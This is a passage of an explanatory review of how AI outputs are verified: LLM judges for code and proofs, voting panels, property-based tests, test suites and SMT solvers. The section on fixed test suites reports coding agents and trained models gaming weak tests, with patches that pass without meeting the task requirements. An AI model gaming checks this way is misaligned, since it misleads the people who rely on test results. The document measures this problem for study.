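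The models missed real bugs more often than artificial ones, which were each made by a single small change to correct code. On 42 designs that had both kinds, the 12 models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. Mahmud suggests that models write faulty code that looks right as a whole, whereas a swapped operator stands out. Benchmarks that use only artificial bugs therefore overstate how reliably judges find real ones.

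#### Overcorrection and faulty labels

Jin and Chen reported in 2026 that judges reject more correct programs when the prompt also asks them to explain the fault and propose a fix. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated their study that November with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The false-rejection rates depend heavily on who decides which programs are correct:

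| Judges and labels | Verdict only | Explain and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, labels also corrected using counterexamples | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Much of the drop between the first two rows is probably due to better models, though Farrag also changed the sampling settings and other parts of the setup. The lower two rows include Java programs as well as the original Python ones.

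Many of the remaining rejections counted as false were actually correct. In one of the three benchmarks, the test code defined its checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 faulty ones. Even after Farrag checked the labels with stronger tests, counterexamples exposed faults in 79 programs still labelled correct. The rates in the last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for such faults mainly in programs that the judges had rejected.

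With either prompt, the six models accepted about 1% of faulty programs, but they differed more in how many correct ones they rejected. With the explain-and-fix prompt, and on the labels checked with stronger tests, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 5% of correct programs, Claude Haiku 5.5 19% and GPT-6 Luna 27%. Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested separately, rejected 4%.

Even a low rate of rejecting correct programs can produce many false alarms when most programs are correct. If 10 of every 100 programs are faulty, a judge with the explain-and-fix rates in the last row of the table would reject about 15, of which 5 would be correct.

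Language-model judges can still make mistakes when they are allowed to run code. Farrag had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, review 300 programs using GPT-6.2 Astra. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 that counted as correct. It ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and tested only that, so its tests could not show whether the original was faulty.

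CodeJudgeBench (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets an easier task, in which the judge picks the better of two programs. Models that reason before they answer do better on it, but the order of the two programs can affect the result. In Mahmud's study of hardware, most models identified the correct module more reliably when they saw both, but Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice on 20 of the 114 pairs when the modules swapped places. In ordinary code review, there is usually no correct version to compare with.

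### Proofs

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose, which no program can check directly, so researchers compare LLM judges with human experts. Many judges of such proofs are too lenient. For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked experts to label 888 model-written proofs in advanced mathematics as valid or invalid, then had 11 models judge them. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 27% of the invalid proofs and rejected 21% of the valid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 51% of the invalid proofs and rejected 6% of the valid ones, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% and rejected 4%.

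These rates probably overstate the errors on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which an earlier judge had been inconsistent. They also did not test any GPT-6 or Claude 5 models, which may do better. A model could be good at writing proofs and still check them poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 was second only to GPT-5.5 at proving undergraduate problems, yet it accepted more invalid proofs than almost any other judge.

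Judges also rejected some invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55% when Kong and colleagues counted only rejections whose explanations matched the experts' analysis.

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) found similar leniency on more ordinary material. Five models attempted 272 university-level problems. Seven LLM judges graded the proofs, as did 48 experts, who spent over 1,000 hours on them. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, passed 38% of those the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%.

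An overall pass rate can hide such errors. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, which was closer to the experts' pass rate than any other judge came. But it passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed. Out of 1,000 proofs, it would wrongly pass about 128 and wrongly fail about 83, and these errors largely cancel out in the overall pass rate.

The judges were too generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new. Several were too harsh in complex analysis, where experts accept routine steps without a full derivation. More detailed instructions did little to help. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter, course-specific marking scheme, the correlation between its scores and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67.

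#### What a reference solution adds

Grading a proof is easier when the judge can compare it with a correct one. Luong and colleagues built ProofAutoGrader by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the candidate proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its scores correlated highly with experts' scores across a range of models. The grader is therefore useful for comparing models, because errors on individual proofs can average out, but any single verdict may still be wrong. Luong and colleagues used human grades for their main results.

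Cheap judges can also match expensive ones when they have a reference solution. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared judges on 200 olympiad proofs from a human-graded collection published by Luong and colleagues. A proof passed if it scored at least 6 out of 7. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision on 87.5% of the proofs, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5%. The difference is within the margin of error, but judging all 200 proofs cost $0.32 with gpt-oss-120b and $32.45 with Claude Opus. About 71.5% of the proofs were failures, so a program that failed every proof would have agreed with the humans about 71.5% of the time.

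Grayzel also cites research in which cheap judges without a reference solution were about 10% less accurate than the best models. This suggests that a reference solution can partly make up for a weaker judge.

Three of these studies used the same open model, and its errors depended greatly on the task. The last row follows from Grayzel's results for all 1,000 proofs in the collection.

| What gpt-oss-120b judged | False acceptance | False rejection |
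|---|---|---|
| Verilog modules, with a specification | 2% | 15% |
| Advanced proofs, without a reference solution | 61% | 5% |
| Olympiad proofs, with a reference solution | 18% | 11% |

The proofs in the middle row were unusually hard to judge, so the reference solution explains only part of the difference between the two rows on proofs. But a team that chose this model for its record on hardware would be wrong to expect it to do as well on proofs.

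#### How often human graders disagree

Experts don't always agree either. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two people then graded 48 of the resulting proofs from 0 to 7. Their marks were identical on 58% of the proofs, within one point on 85%, and within two points on 94%.

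Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement between graders with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large differences most heavily. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two human graders reached 0.76, and none of the 20 models tested agreed that well with the human marks. The sample is small and covers only six problems, but 0.76 is a more realistic target for models than perfect agreement.

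People agree more often when they only have to pass or fail a proof. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90% agreement in mathematics competitions. Grayzel's best judges reached about 87%, which suggests that some of their apparent errors may be close decisions on which a second expert would also have disagreed with the first. Competitions and research projects can also resolve disagreements between people. For example, Gonzalez and colleagues assigned two experts to each problem where possible and brought in a third when the two disagreed.

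### Why panels of judges help little

A majority vote can correct most mistakes if the judges err independently, but not if they tend to be wrong about the same items. Nine independent judges that were each right 70% of the time would give a correct majority about 90% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 relies on this independence.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of independent votes that they are worth is approximately

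k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%.

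Grayzel's results show the same pattern for proofs, although Kohli's task involved neither mathematics nor code. Grayzel combined three cheap judges on the full set of 1,000 proofs. The published figures imply that the judges individually accepted about 9.5%, 18% and 28% of the proofs that humans had rejected. About 7% of those rejected proofs got past all three judges, compared with the 0.5% or so expected if the judges' errors were independent.

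Requiring all three judges to pass a proof, rather than a majority, lowered false acceptance from 16% to 7% but raised false rejection from 9% to 22%. The stricter rule is therefore useful when accepting a wrong proof is worse than rejecting a correct one. But unanimous approval is much weaker evidence than it appears, because human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three judges passed.

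Asking one model several times helps even less. Mahmud asked each of three models for five verdicts on every hardware module. Each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93–94% of the modules, and a majority vote never improved accuracy. Voting can remove random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Why judges weaken as the systems they grade improve

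Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge the solutions of all 15 without seeing the correct answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the other judges showed the same trend.

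Weak models often contradict themselves or make visible calculation errors. A stronger model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the rest of its solution looks sound. Zhou and colleagues used a separate model to look for surface errors and found fewer in the solutions of stronger models.

Harder problems cause a different error, in which judges can reject a correct solution because their own is wrong. The judges often worked out their own solution and compared it with the one they were judging. On the hard problems, 39% of the false rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. Judges that could solve more problems were generally more accurate, but extra ability made little difference on the hardest ones.

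These experiments used models up to GPT-4o, so the exact rates are out of date. They show that an error rate measured on last year's outputs may be too low for this year's. They do not show that judges are getting worse over time, because judges improve along with the systems they grade. None of the solvers had learned to exploit the judge, which is a further risk when its verdict is used as the reward in training.

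Rule-based answer checkers also make more mistakes as models improve, because stronger models solve problems that have more complicated answers, which the rules may not cover. The checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness* rejected more correct answers from stronger models, but nearly all the answers they accepted were still correct.

### The case for judges

Judges have improved quickly at the tasks they had done worst on. On the same Python programs and labels, Jin and Chen's judges rejected 42% of the programs labelled correct, and Farrag's newer judges rejected 15%. In 39 cases, Farrag's systematic search found a new fault in a program labelled correct, and in 29 of them a judge had already identified the fault. Judges can therefore find errors that a test suite misses, and running the program on the relevant input can confirm them.

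A judge can also explain a fault and propose a fix. When Farrag's models correctly rejected a faulty program, their proposed fixes passed the available tests 93% of the time, or 85% with the two strongest test suites. Two other models, acting as judges, rated 99.5% of the explanations as identifying the fault. A failed test shows which input the program mishandled, but the programmer still has to find the cause. The fixes need testing too, since 17.5% of the fixes the models proposed for supposedly correct programs failed the tests or did not run.

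Language-model judges can award partial credit. A proof assistant rejects both a proof with one missing step and a page of nonsense, while a human examiner might give the first 6 marks out of 7 and the second none. Expensive models seem to be better at awarding partial credit. In Grayzel's comparison of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7's marks had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the human marks, against 0.62 for gpt-oss-120b, although the two models were about equally good at deciding which proofs should pass.

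A language-model judge can read a proof in any branch of mathematics as it was written, without anyone formalising it first. Grayzel expects most proofs to still be graded in natural language until formal tools cover the breadth of research mathematics. The cheapest judge in that study costs $0.0016 a proof, so it can at least read all of them, and people can then check the most important ones.

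## How do property tests work, and what does passing them show?

Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced property testing in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell. Many other languages have similar libraries, including Hypothesis for Python. These libraries produce the inputs and run the tests, but a person or a language model still has to write the rule that the program should obey and describe the valid inputs.

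### From a rule to a counterexample

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the claim behind a property test as

∀x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)).

Here f is the program, pre(x) means that x is a valid input, and P is the property, a condition relating the input to the output. For the largest-element function, the valid inputs are non-empty lists of integers, and P combines the two conditions from the specification. In Hypothesis, the whole test takes five lines:

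```
@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=1))
def test_largest(xs):
    r = largest(xs)
    assert r in xs
    assert all(x <= r for x in xs)
```

The first line is the generator, which produces random non-empty lists of integers. The third line runs the function, and the last two lines check the property. Hypothesis repeats this for 100 lists by default and stops early if a check fails.

The first failing input is often long and cluttered, so the library shrinks it by searching for a simpler input that still fails. Suppose the faulty function from the first section fails on [-37, -5, -812], where it returns 0. In outline, the library first tries removing elements and finds that [-812] still fails. It can't remove the remaining element, because the empty list is not a valid input, so it tries simpler numbers. The function returns the correct result for [0] but not for [-1], so the library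 reports [-1]. This makes it much easier to see that negative numbers cause the problem.

The test needs both conditions. The faulty function starts its running best at 0 and only raises it, so no element can exceed the result, and the second condition holds for every list. A test without the line `assert r in xs` would therefore never catch the bug. A function that always returns the first element would pass a test with only that line, even though it returns 3 for [3, 7].

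Incomplete properties are easy to write by accident. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order. A function that loses some elements will pass. To catch it, the test must also check that the output contains the same elements as the input.

### Common kinds of property

Few programs have a rule as short and complete as the one for finding the largest element, so testers usually check several partial rules. Most of these take one of four forms.

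An invariant is a condition every output must meet. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had a language model write property tests for popular Python packages. One test checked the invariant that NumPy, a numerical library, never returns a negative sample from the Wald distribution, which produces only positive numbers. Rounding errors sometimes made the samples negative, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

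A round-trip property requires that undoing an operation gives back the original input, as when a program compresses a file and then decompresses it. In a library for Amazon's cloud services, the model tested a function that splits a dictionary into chunks. Joining the chunks should have restored the dictionary, but the function kept returning the first chunk. Round-trip tests can miss serious faults. If "compress" and "decompress" both return their input unchanged, the test passes even though the file was never compressed.

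A third kind of property compares the program with a reference, such as a slower but simpler program for the same task. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) tests a largest-element function by comparing its result with the last element of the sorted list. The reference can also be another part of the same program. One test in Naziri and colleagues' study requested the same value through two PostgreSQL functions, and one returned a number while the other returned an empty result. A disagreement proves that at least one of the two is wrong, but not which one. If both contain the same mistake, the test passes.

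Testers can also check relations between outputs, known as metamorphic properties, when nobody knows the exact output to expect. For example, sin(π − x) should equal sin(x), up to rounding. A language-model server has no single correct reply to a prompt, but with fixed settings its reply should not depend on which other requests it is handling. These relations are usually too weak to use alone, since a function that always returns 0 also satisfies the rule for sines.

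Naziri and colleagues estimate that, in a sample of 500 model-written tests, 54% mainly checked a condition on a single result. Another 21% compared related runs, 19% compared the program with another implementation, and 3.5% checked a round trip. The program not crashing was the only thing checked by 1.5% of the tests.

### The arithmetic of passing

Suppose a bug affects a share p of the inputs a generator produces, and the generator draws each input independently. A single test misses the bug with probability 1 − p, so n tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

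| Share of generated inputs that trigger the bug | Chance that 100 tests miss it | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A default run of 100 tests is therefore good at finding common bugs and poor at finding rare ones.

The same formula gives an upper limit on p after a run with no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 100 passes, a tester can be 95% confident that the program breaks the property on no more than about 3% of generated inputs, and after 1,000 passes, on no more than about 0.3%. A tester would need about three million tests to have a 95% chance of finding a bug that affects one in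 a million generated inputs.

This limit applies only to inputs from the generator used in the tests. The faulty largest-element function fails when every number in the list is negative. If each number is negative half the time, a one-element list exposes the bug half the time, but a ten-element list does so only once in 1,024. If the generator makes only ten-element lists, 100 tests would miss the bug 91% of the time. If it makes only positive numbers, the tests would never find the bug. Users may also supply a different mix of inputs than the generator does, and an attacker will look for inputs that fail.

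Running more tests eventually stops helping. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran growing numbers of random tests on faulty programs submitted to programming contests. The share caught rose quickly, then levelled off below 100%. They attribute this plateau to correlation between the tests, and they estimate the effective number of tests with the same formula that Kohli applied to panels of judges.

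The plateau is consistent with (1 − p)ⁿ because p differs from bug to bug, and the formula falls to zero as n grows only when p is above zero. Suppose half the bugs affect 10% of the generated inputs and the other half affect none. Then 100 tests miss about half the bugs, and so would a million. Putting the average p of 5% into the formula would wrongly suggest that 100 tests miss a bug only 0.6% of the time. To find the remaining bugs, the tester needs a different generator.

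### Properties written by language models

Property testing has been less popular than ordinary unit testing, largely because good properties are hard to think of. Language models can help by reading a program's documentation and writing property tests that check whether the program behaves as documented.

Maaz and colleagues, including the Hypothesis maintainer Hatfield-Dodds, built an agent that writes property tests using Claude Opus 4.1. It reads a module's code and documentation, picks out rules that the code is meant to follow, and writes and runs Hypothesis tests for them. When a test fails, the agent considers whether the failure is a false alarm. If it is, the agent revises the test. Otherwise, it writes a bug report. The agent produced 984 reports on 100 Python packages, at an average cost of $5.56 per report.

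Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% to be real bugs, and 32% to be both real and worth sending to the maintainers. They drew these 50 from the top 80% of reports as scored by a model, so the rate for all 984 may be lower. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score on a later, stricter marking scheme, 18 were real bugs.

Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with the newer Claude Opus 5 on ten larger programs, including databases, compilers and the remote-login program OpenSSH. They checked 30 of the distinct test failures by hand, and only 9 were real bugs. For a separate bug hunt, they had a model discard likely false alarms, then read and reproduced each remaining bug themselves before reporting it. They filed 180 reports. Maintainers confirmed 65 new bugs, fixed 23 of them, and rejected 3 reports. Another 44 reports described real bugs that other people had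 already found, and 68 were awaiting a decision.

| What reviewers examined | Share that were real bugs |
|---|---|
| Raw test failures, Naziri and colleagues | 30% of 30 |
| Agent's bug reports, Maaz and colleagues | 56% of 50 |
| Agent's top-scoring reports, Maaz and colleagues | 86% of 21 |
| Reports filed after human review and since decided, Naziri and colleagues | 97% of 112 |

The samples are small and the programs differ, but it is plausible that most raw failures of model-written tests are false alarms and that careful filtering removes nearly all of them. The remaining bugs are valuable because other automatic tools would have missed most of them. Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes or hangs, which a tool can detect without knowing what the program should do, and the other 156 concerned wrong results.

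These two studies can't show how many bugs the agent missed, because nobody knows how many the programs contain. To measure this, *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and had models look for them with only the documentation as a guide to correct behaviour. A test counted as finding a bug if it failed on the faulty library and passed once the researchers removed that bug. When told to write property tests, the models found between 42% and 83% of the bugs. The researchers chose bugs that ordinary random inputs rarely trigger, so models may do better on typical bugs. But every planted bug broke a documented rule that a property test could check, which is not true of all bugs in real software.

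The models often identified the right rule but tested it on the wrong inputs. In about 31% of the failures the team examined, the generator's range did not include the values that triggered the bug. In another 31%, the model used `assume`, a Hypothesis command that discards unwanted inputs, and threw away the inputs that would have exposed the bug. The same thing would happen if someone testing the largest-element function ignored lists without a positive number.

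The share of bugs found also depended on the instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81% of the bugs when told to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation, but 39% when asked to write a test that fails. With the simpler request, it usually stopped after finding one bug.

Some documented rules are hard to test because the program doesn't show what it did. The manual for cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule, explains which lines of a file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie never reports how it read a line. In Naziri and colleagues' study, Claude tested this rule using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. It wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line in question, so an error would show that cronie had read the line as another setting.

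### Fixed test suites as graders

Most coding benchmarks grade programs with a fixed set of unit tests. Fixed tests can find as many bugs as property tests. Tanaka and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds for 16 faulty programs and removed any invalid tests. Each kind caught 11 of the faults, and together they caught 13. The property tests were better at finding some inputs that made a program too slow, while the unit tests caught some special cases that random generation missed. A fixed suite's main weakness is that it may contain only a few tests.

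HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python problems, averages 7.7 tests per problem. An extended version, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extra tests lower models' pass rates by up to 19–29%, depending on how many attempts each model gets. When Tanaka and colleagues ran the extended tests on HumanEval's reference solutions, 21 of the 164 solutions failed.

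Stricter tests can also be wrong. MBPP, another set of Python problems, has about 3 tests per problem, while its extended version has about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model using the original tests as the reward, then examined 2,821 cases in which its programs passed those tests but failed the extended ones. Zhang estimates that about 48% of these programs were definitely wrong. The figures for two other models were 45% and 63%. Some of the extended tests are themselves faulty, so the remaining cases can't all be counted as errors by the original tests. When the original tests accept a wrong program, they accept it every time, so a model trained on their results is rewarded each time it writes that program.

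Larger benchmarks have similar problems. LiveCodeBench uses tests built with the help of language models. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed these tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming website with its own private tests. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of the solutions to hard problems.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software, and 93 developers reviewed its tasks and tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for patches that pass a task's tests without properly solving it. The first version of the study reported such patches for 14 of 49 tasks, or 28.5%, a figure other papers still quote. Rajan later lowered the rate to 22.4% because the patches for three of those tasks passed only because they contained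 the correct fix.

The corrected rate still depends on how a wrong patch is defined and how hard someone searches for one. It counts any patch that behaves differently from the reference on some input, and a few of these may be valid alternatives. Counting only patches that a human reader labelled as hacks gives 16.3%, and counting only differences on inputs that the task mentions gives 8.2%. The rate rose to 32.0% when a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, searched for patches, and to 57.8% when the model could see part of the correct fix.

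These rates measure what the tests would accept, not how often models submit such patches. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,487 runs in which coding agents had passed the official tests of five benchmarks, and concluded that 34.4% of them violated the task's requirements. Counting those runs as failures lowered the agents' overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

### Tests written by language models

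Language models can write far more tests than people have time to write, but many of those tests reject correct programs. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 619 software tasks and 82,579 patches that coding agents wrote for them. Models wrote tests from each task's description, and the researchers compared the results with those of the official tests, excluding tasks whose official tests looked unreliable.

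| Model that wrote the tests | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% |

GPT-5.6's tests caught the most incorrect patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 patches, 200 of them correct, the tests would pass about 100 correct patches and as many as 91 incorrect ones. A mechanical checker can therefore make as many mistakes as a poor LLM judge if a model writes its rules badly.

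Lu and colleagues also counted the tasks for which a model's tests failed on the original faulty program, passed on the reference fix, and classified every other patch correctly. The best model, GPT-5.6, did this on 9.2% of tasks. Its tests gave the right results for the original program and the reference fix on 59% of tasks, so checking only those two programs makes the tests look much better than they are.

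One task concerned Caddy, a web server that failed to start when its settings listed more than one default address. GPT-5.6's test required an error when the list was empty, which the task description doesn't mention. It also ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. The description doesn't specify an order, however, so the official tests aren't a definitive guide to what the task requires either.

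Models may also repeat their mistakes in their tests. For example, a model that writes a function that doesn't handle negative numbers may also leave them out of its tests. In experiments with older open models, Ma and colleagues found that many model-written tests had incorrect expected answers, and that models' solutions passed their own tests much more often than the official tests.

A correct reference program can expose many bad tests, since any test it fails is suspect. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to strengthen weak suites, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the correct fix. Some imported code incorrectly, and others checked for the opposite of the documented behavior. Developers writing new software don't have a reference solution to check tests against, though benchmarks usually do.

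### Is it a bug or a bad property?

When a property test fails, the program may be wrong, the property may require something the program was never meant to do, or the generator may have produced an invalid input. The counterexample doesn't show which of these happened, so somebody has to decide what the program should do.

Sometimes the documentation settles whether a behavior is a bug. The manual for the ArangoDB database describes a function that replaces every occurrence of one piece of text with another. When the original text was empty, the function returned a null value with a warning instead of an empty text. The maintainers agreed with Naziri and colleagues that this was a bug and merged a fix the next day.

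A test can also fail because the rule it checks is mistaken, even if the rule seems obvious. Maaz and colleagues' agent tested that the Easter function in the Python package dateutil always returned a Sunday. The test failed for various years when the function used the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that the function was working as intended, because the calendars differ, but admitted that its behaviour was confusing. The agent also expected LookupDict, a class in the requests package, to behave like the ordinary Python dictionary it is based on, but a maintainer had already told another user that it was never meant to.

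Experienced people can disagree about such cases. Before discussing their verdicts, the two reviewers in Maaz and colleagues' study had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.31. The reviewers in Naziri and colleagues' study reached 0.69. They had agreed in advance to count a failure as a bug if it violated the documentation, exposed a security defect, or disagreed with another implementation of the same specified behaviour.

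An LLM judge can help with this decision, but it shouldn't replace checks that a computer can run. Rajan asked a judge whether newly written tests would catch particular wrong patches. Of the 61 tests that the judge approved and that Rajan could check by running them, only 31 passed the correct fix and failed the wrong patch. Of the rest, 14 failed the correct fix and 16 passed both.

Yao and colleagues divide the work more sensibly. One model writes a test for a requirement that a patch may violate, and the system keeps the test only if the reference solution passes it and the patch fails it. A second model then decides whether the task description requires the tested behaviour. This second check guards against tests that reject a patch merely because it differs from the reference in an unimportant way.

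The final decision on whether a patch is wrong can still change the result greatly. On DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues judged 43.5% of the passing runs wrong. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches on a newer version of the benchmark and found that 542 (40%) gave a different answer from the reference on some stated requirement. After three rounds of review by language models, Rajan confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong, and describes that figure as a minimum. The two studies used different models and runs, but they found similar shares of patches that failed a test or differed from the reference, which suggests that much of the gap comes from how strictly the reviewers interpreted the tasks.

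## How do SMT solvers and model checkers decide a claim?

A property test runs a program on a sample of inputs, so it misses any counterexample that its generator doesn't produce. An SMT solver treats the inputs as unknowns in a set of formulas and works out whether any values could make the claim false. A model checker checks systems that run over time, such as a database spread across several machines, by following every sequence of steps that a description of the system allows.

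### Asking for a counterexample

To prove a claim with an SMT solver, a person or tool gives it the assumptions and the negation of the claim, and the solver checks whether they can all be true at once. The answer "unsat" means they can't, which proves the claim, while "sat" comes with a counterexample.

Consider a program that searches a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. At each step it computes the midpoint of two positions, lo and hi. The claim is that whenever 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi, the midpoint (lo + hi)/2, rounded down, lies between lo and hi. In SMT-LIB, the standard input language for these solvers, the query takes six lines:

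```
(declare-const lo Int)
(declare-const hi Int)
(define-fun mid () Int (div (+ lo hi) 2))
(assert (<= 0 lo hi))
(assert (not (<= lo mid hi)))
(check-sat)
```

The second assertion negates the claim. The solver returns "unsat", which we can confirm by hand. If m is the midpoint, rounded down, then 2m ≤ lo + hi ≤ 2m + 1. If the claim fails, m is below lo or above hi.

- If m is below lo, then m + 1 ≤ lo. Add lo + hi ≤ 2m + 1, lo ≤ hi, and twice m + 1 ≤ lo. All the unknowns cancel, leaving 2 ≤ 1.
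- If m is above hi, then hi + 1 ≤ m. Add 2m ≤ lo + hi, lo ≤ hi, and twice hi + 1 ≤ m. This leaves 2 ≤ 0.

Both cases are impossible, so the claim holds for all integers.

But it fails for the integers in most programs. A 32-bit integer in Java can be no larger than 2³¹ − 1, and a sum above that wraps around to a negative number. If lo and hi are both 2³⁰, their sum is 2³¹, which wraps to −2³¹, and half of that is −2³⁰, which is below lo. If the query declares lo and hi as 32-bit values and uses wrapping addition, the solver returns "sat". Erkok runs this kind of check in *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch* and gets an overflow at lo = hi = 2,147,483,647, where the computed midpoint is −1.

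Programmers made this mistake for decades. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported it in the binary search he had written for Java's standard library, where it had gone unnoticed for about nine years. It appears only in arrays with at least 2³⁰ (about a billion) elements. A well-known programming book contained the same bug, even though its author had proved the code correct and then tested it. The proof treated the midpoint as an average of ordinary whole numbers, which cannot overflow.

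Bloch rightly concludes that programmers must test their code as well as prove it correct, but a test would have caught this bug only if someone had thought to use a billion-element array. A solver finds it at once if the query describes the numbers correctly. Erkok's example also proves that a repaired formula, lo + (hi − lo)/2, gives the right midpoint for 32-bit integers.

The solver's verdict applies only to the formulas it receives, so the numbers in them must behave like the numbers in the program. Microsoft's *Arithmetic*, part of the guide to its Z3 solver, warns users not to confuse Z3's integers with machine integers. Python's integers grow as needed, so the first query is right for Python but wrong for Java. The C standard leaves the result undefined when a signed sum overflows. One of Bloch's original repairs for C relied on wraparound, and a reader pointed out in 2008 that the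 standard doesn't guarantee it.

Division by zero can cause similar trouble. In Z3, x/0 may take any value, but many programs stop with an error. A query that doesn't rule out zero can therefore produce a counterexample that could never happen, or prove a claim about a program that crashes.

### How the solver searches

An SMT solver combines a search over true-or-false choices with a separate procedure for each kind of data. *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the solver first replaces each basic statement, such as "m < lo", with a true-or-false variable. A Boolean search finds values for these variables that fit the logical structure of the query. A procedure for arithmetic, or whatever other theory the query uses, then checks whether the chosen statements can all be true at once. If they can't, the procedure returns the conflict as a new constraint and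 the search continues.

In the midpoint query, the Boolean search might first make "m < lo" true. The arithmetic procedure finds the contradiction 2 ≤ 1 and rules that choice out. The search then tries "m > hi", which leads to 2 ≤ 0. No choices remain, so the solver returns "unsat".

Whether a solver can always finish depends on the theory. The table draws on Microsoft's guide and the Z3 developers' notes on complexity.

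| Kind of formula | Example | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Equalities with unspecified functions | If a = b, then f(a) = f(b) | Decidable |
| Linear arithmetic on real numbers | x + y/2 ≤ 3 | Decidable, and usually fast |
| Linear arithmetic on integers | 3a + b ≤ 3 | Decidable, but some queries take very long |
| Fixed-width integers | The 32-bit midpoint | Decidable, because the cases are finite in number, but sometimes very slow |
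| Real numbers with products of unknowns | x² + y² < 1 | Decidable in theory but very expensive; Z3 may return "unknown" or fail to finish |
| Integers with products of unknowns | x² − 2y² = 1 | Undecidable, though solvers handle many cases |
| Statements with "for every" | No element of the list exceeds r | Often undecidable; solvers try selected instances and may return "unknown" |

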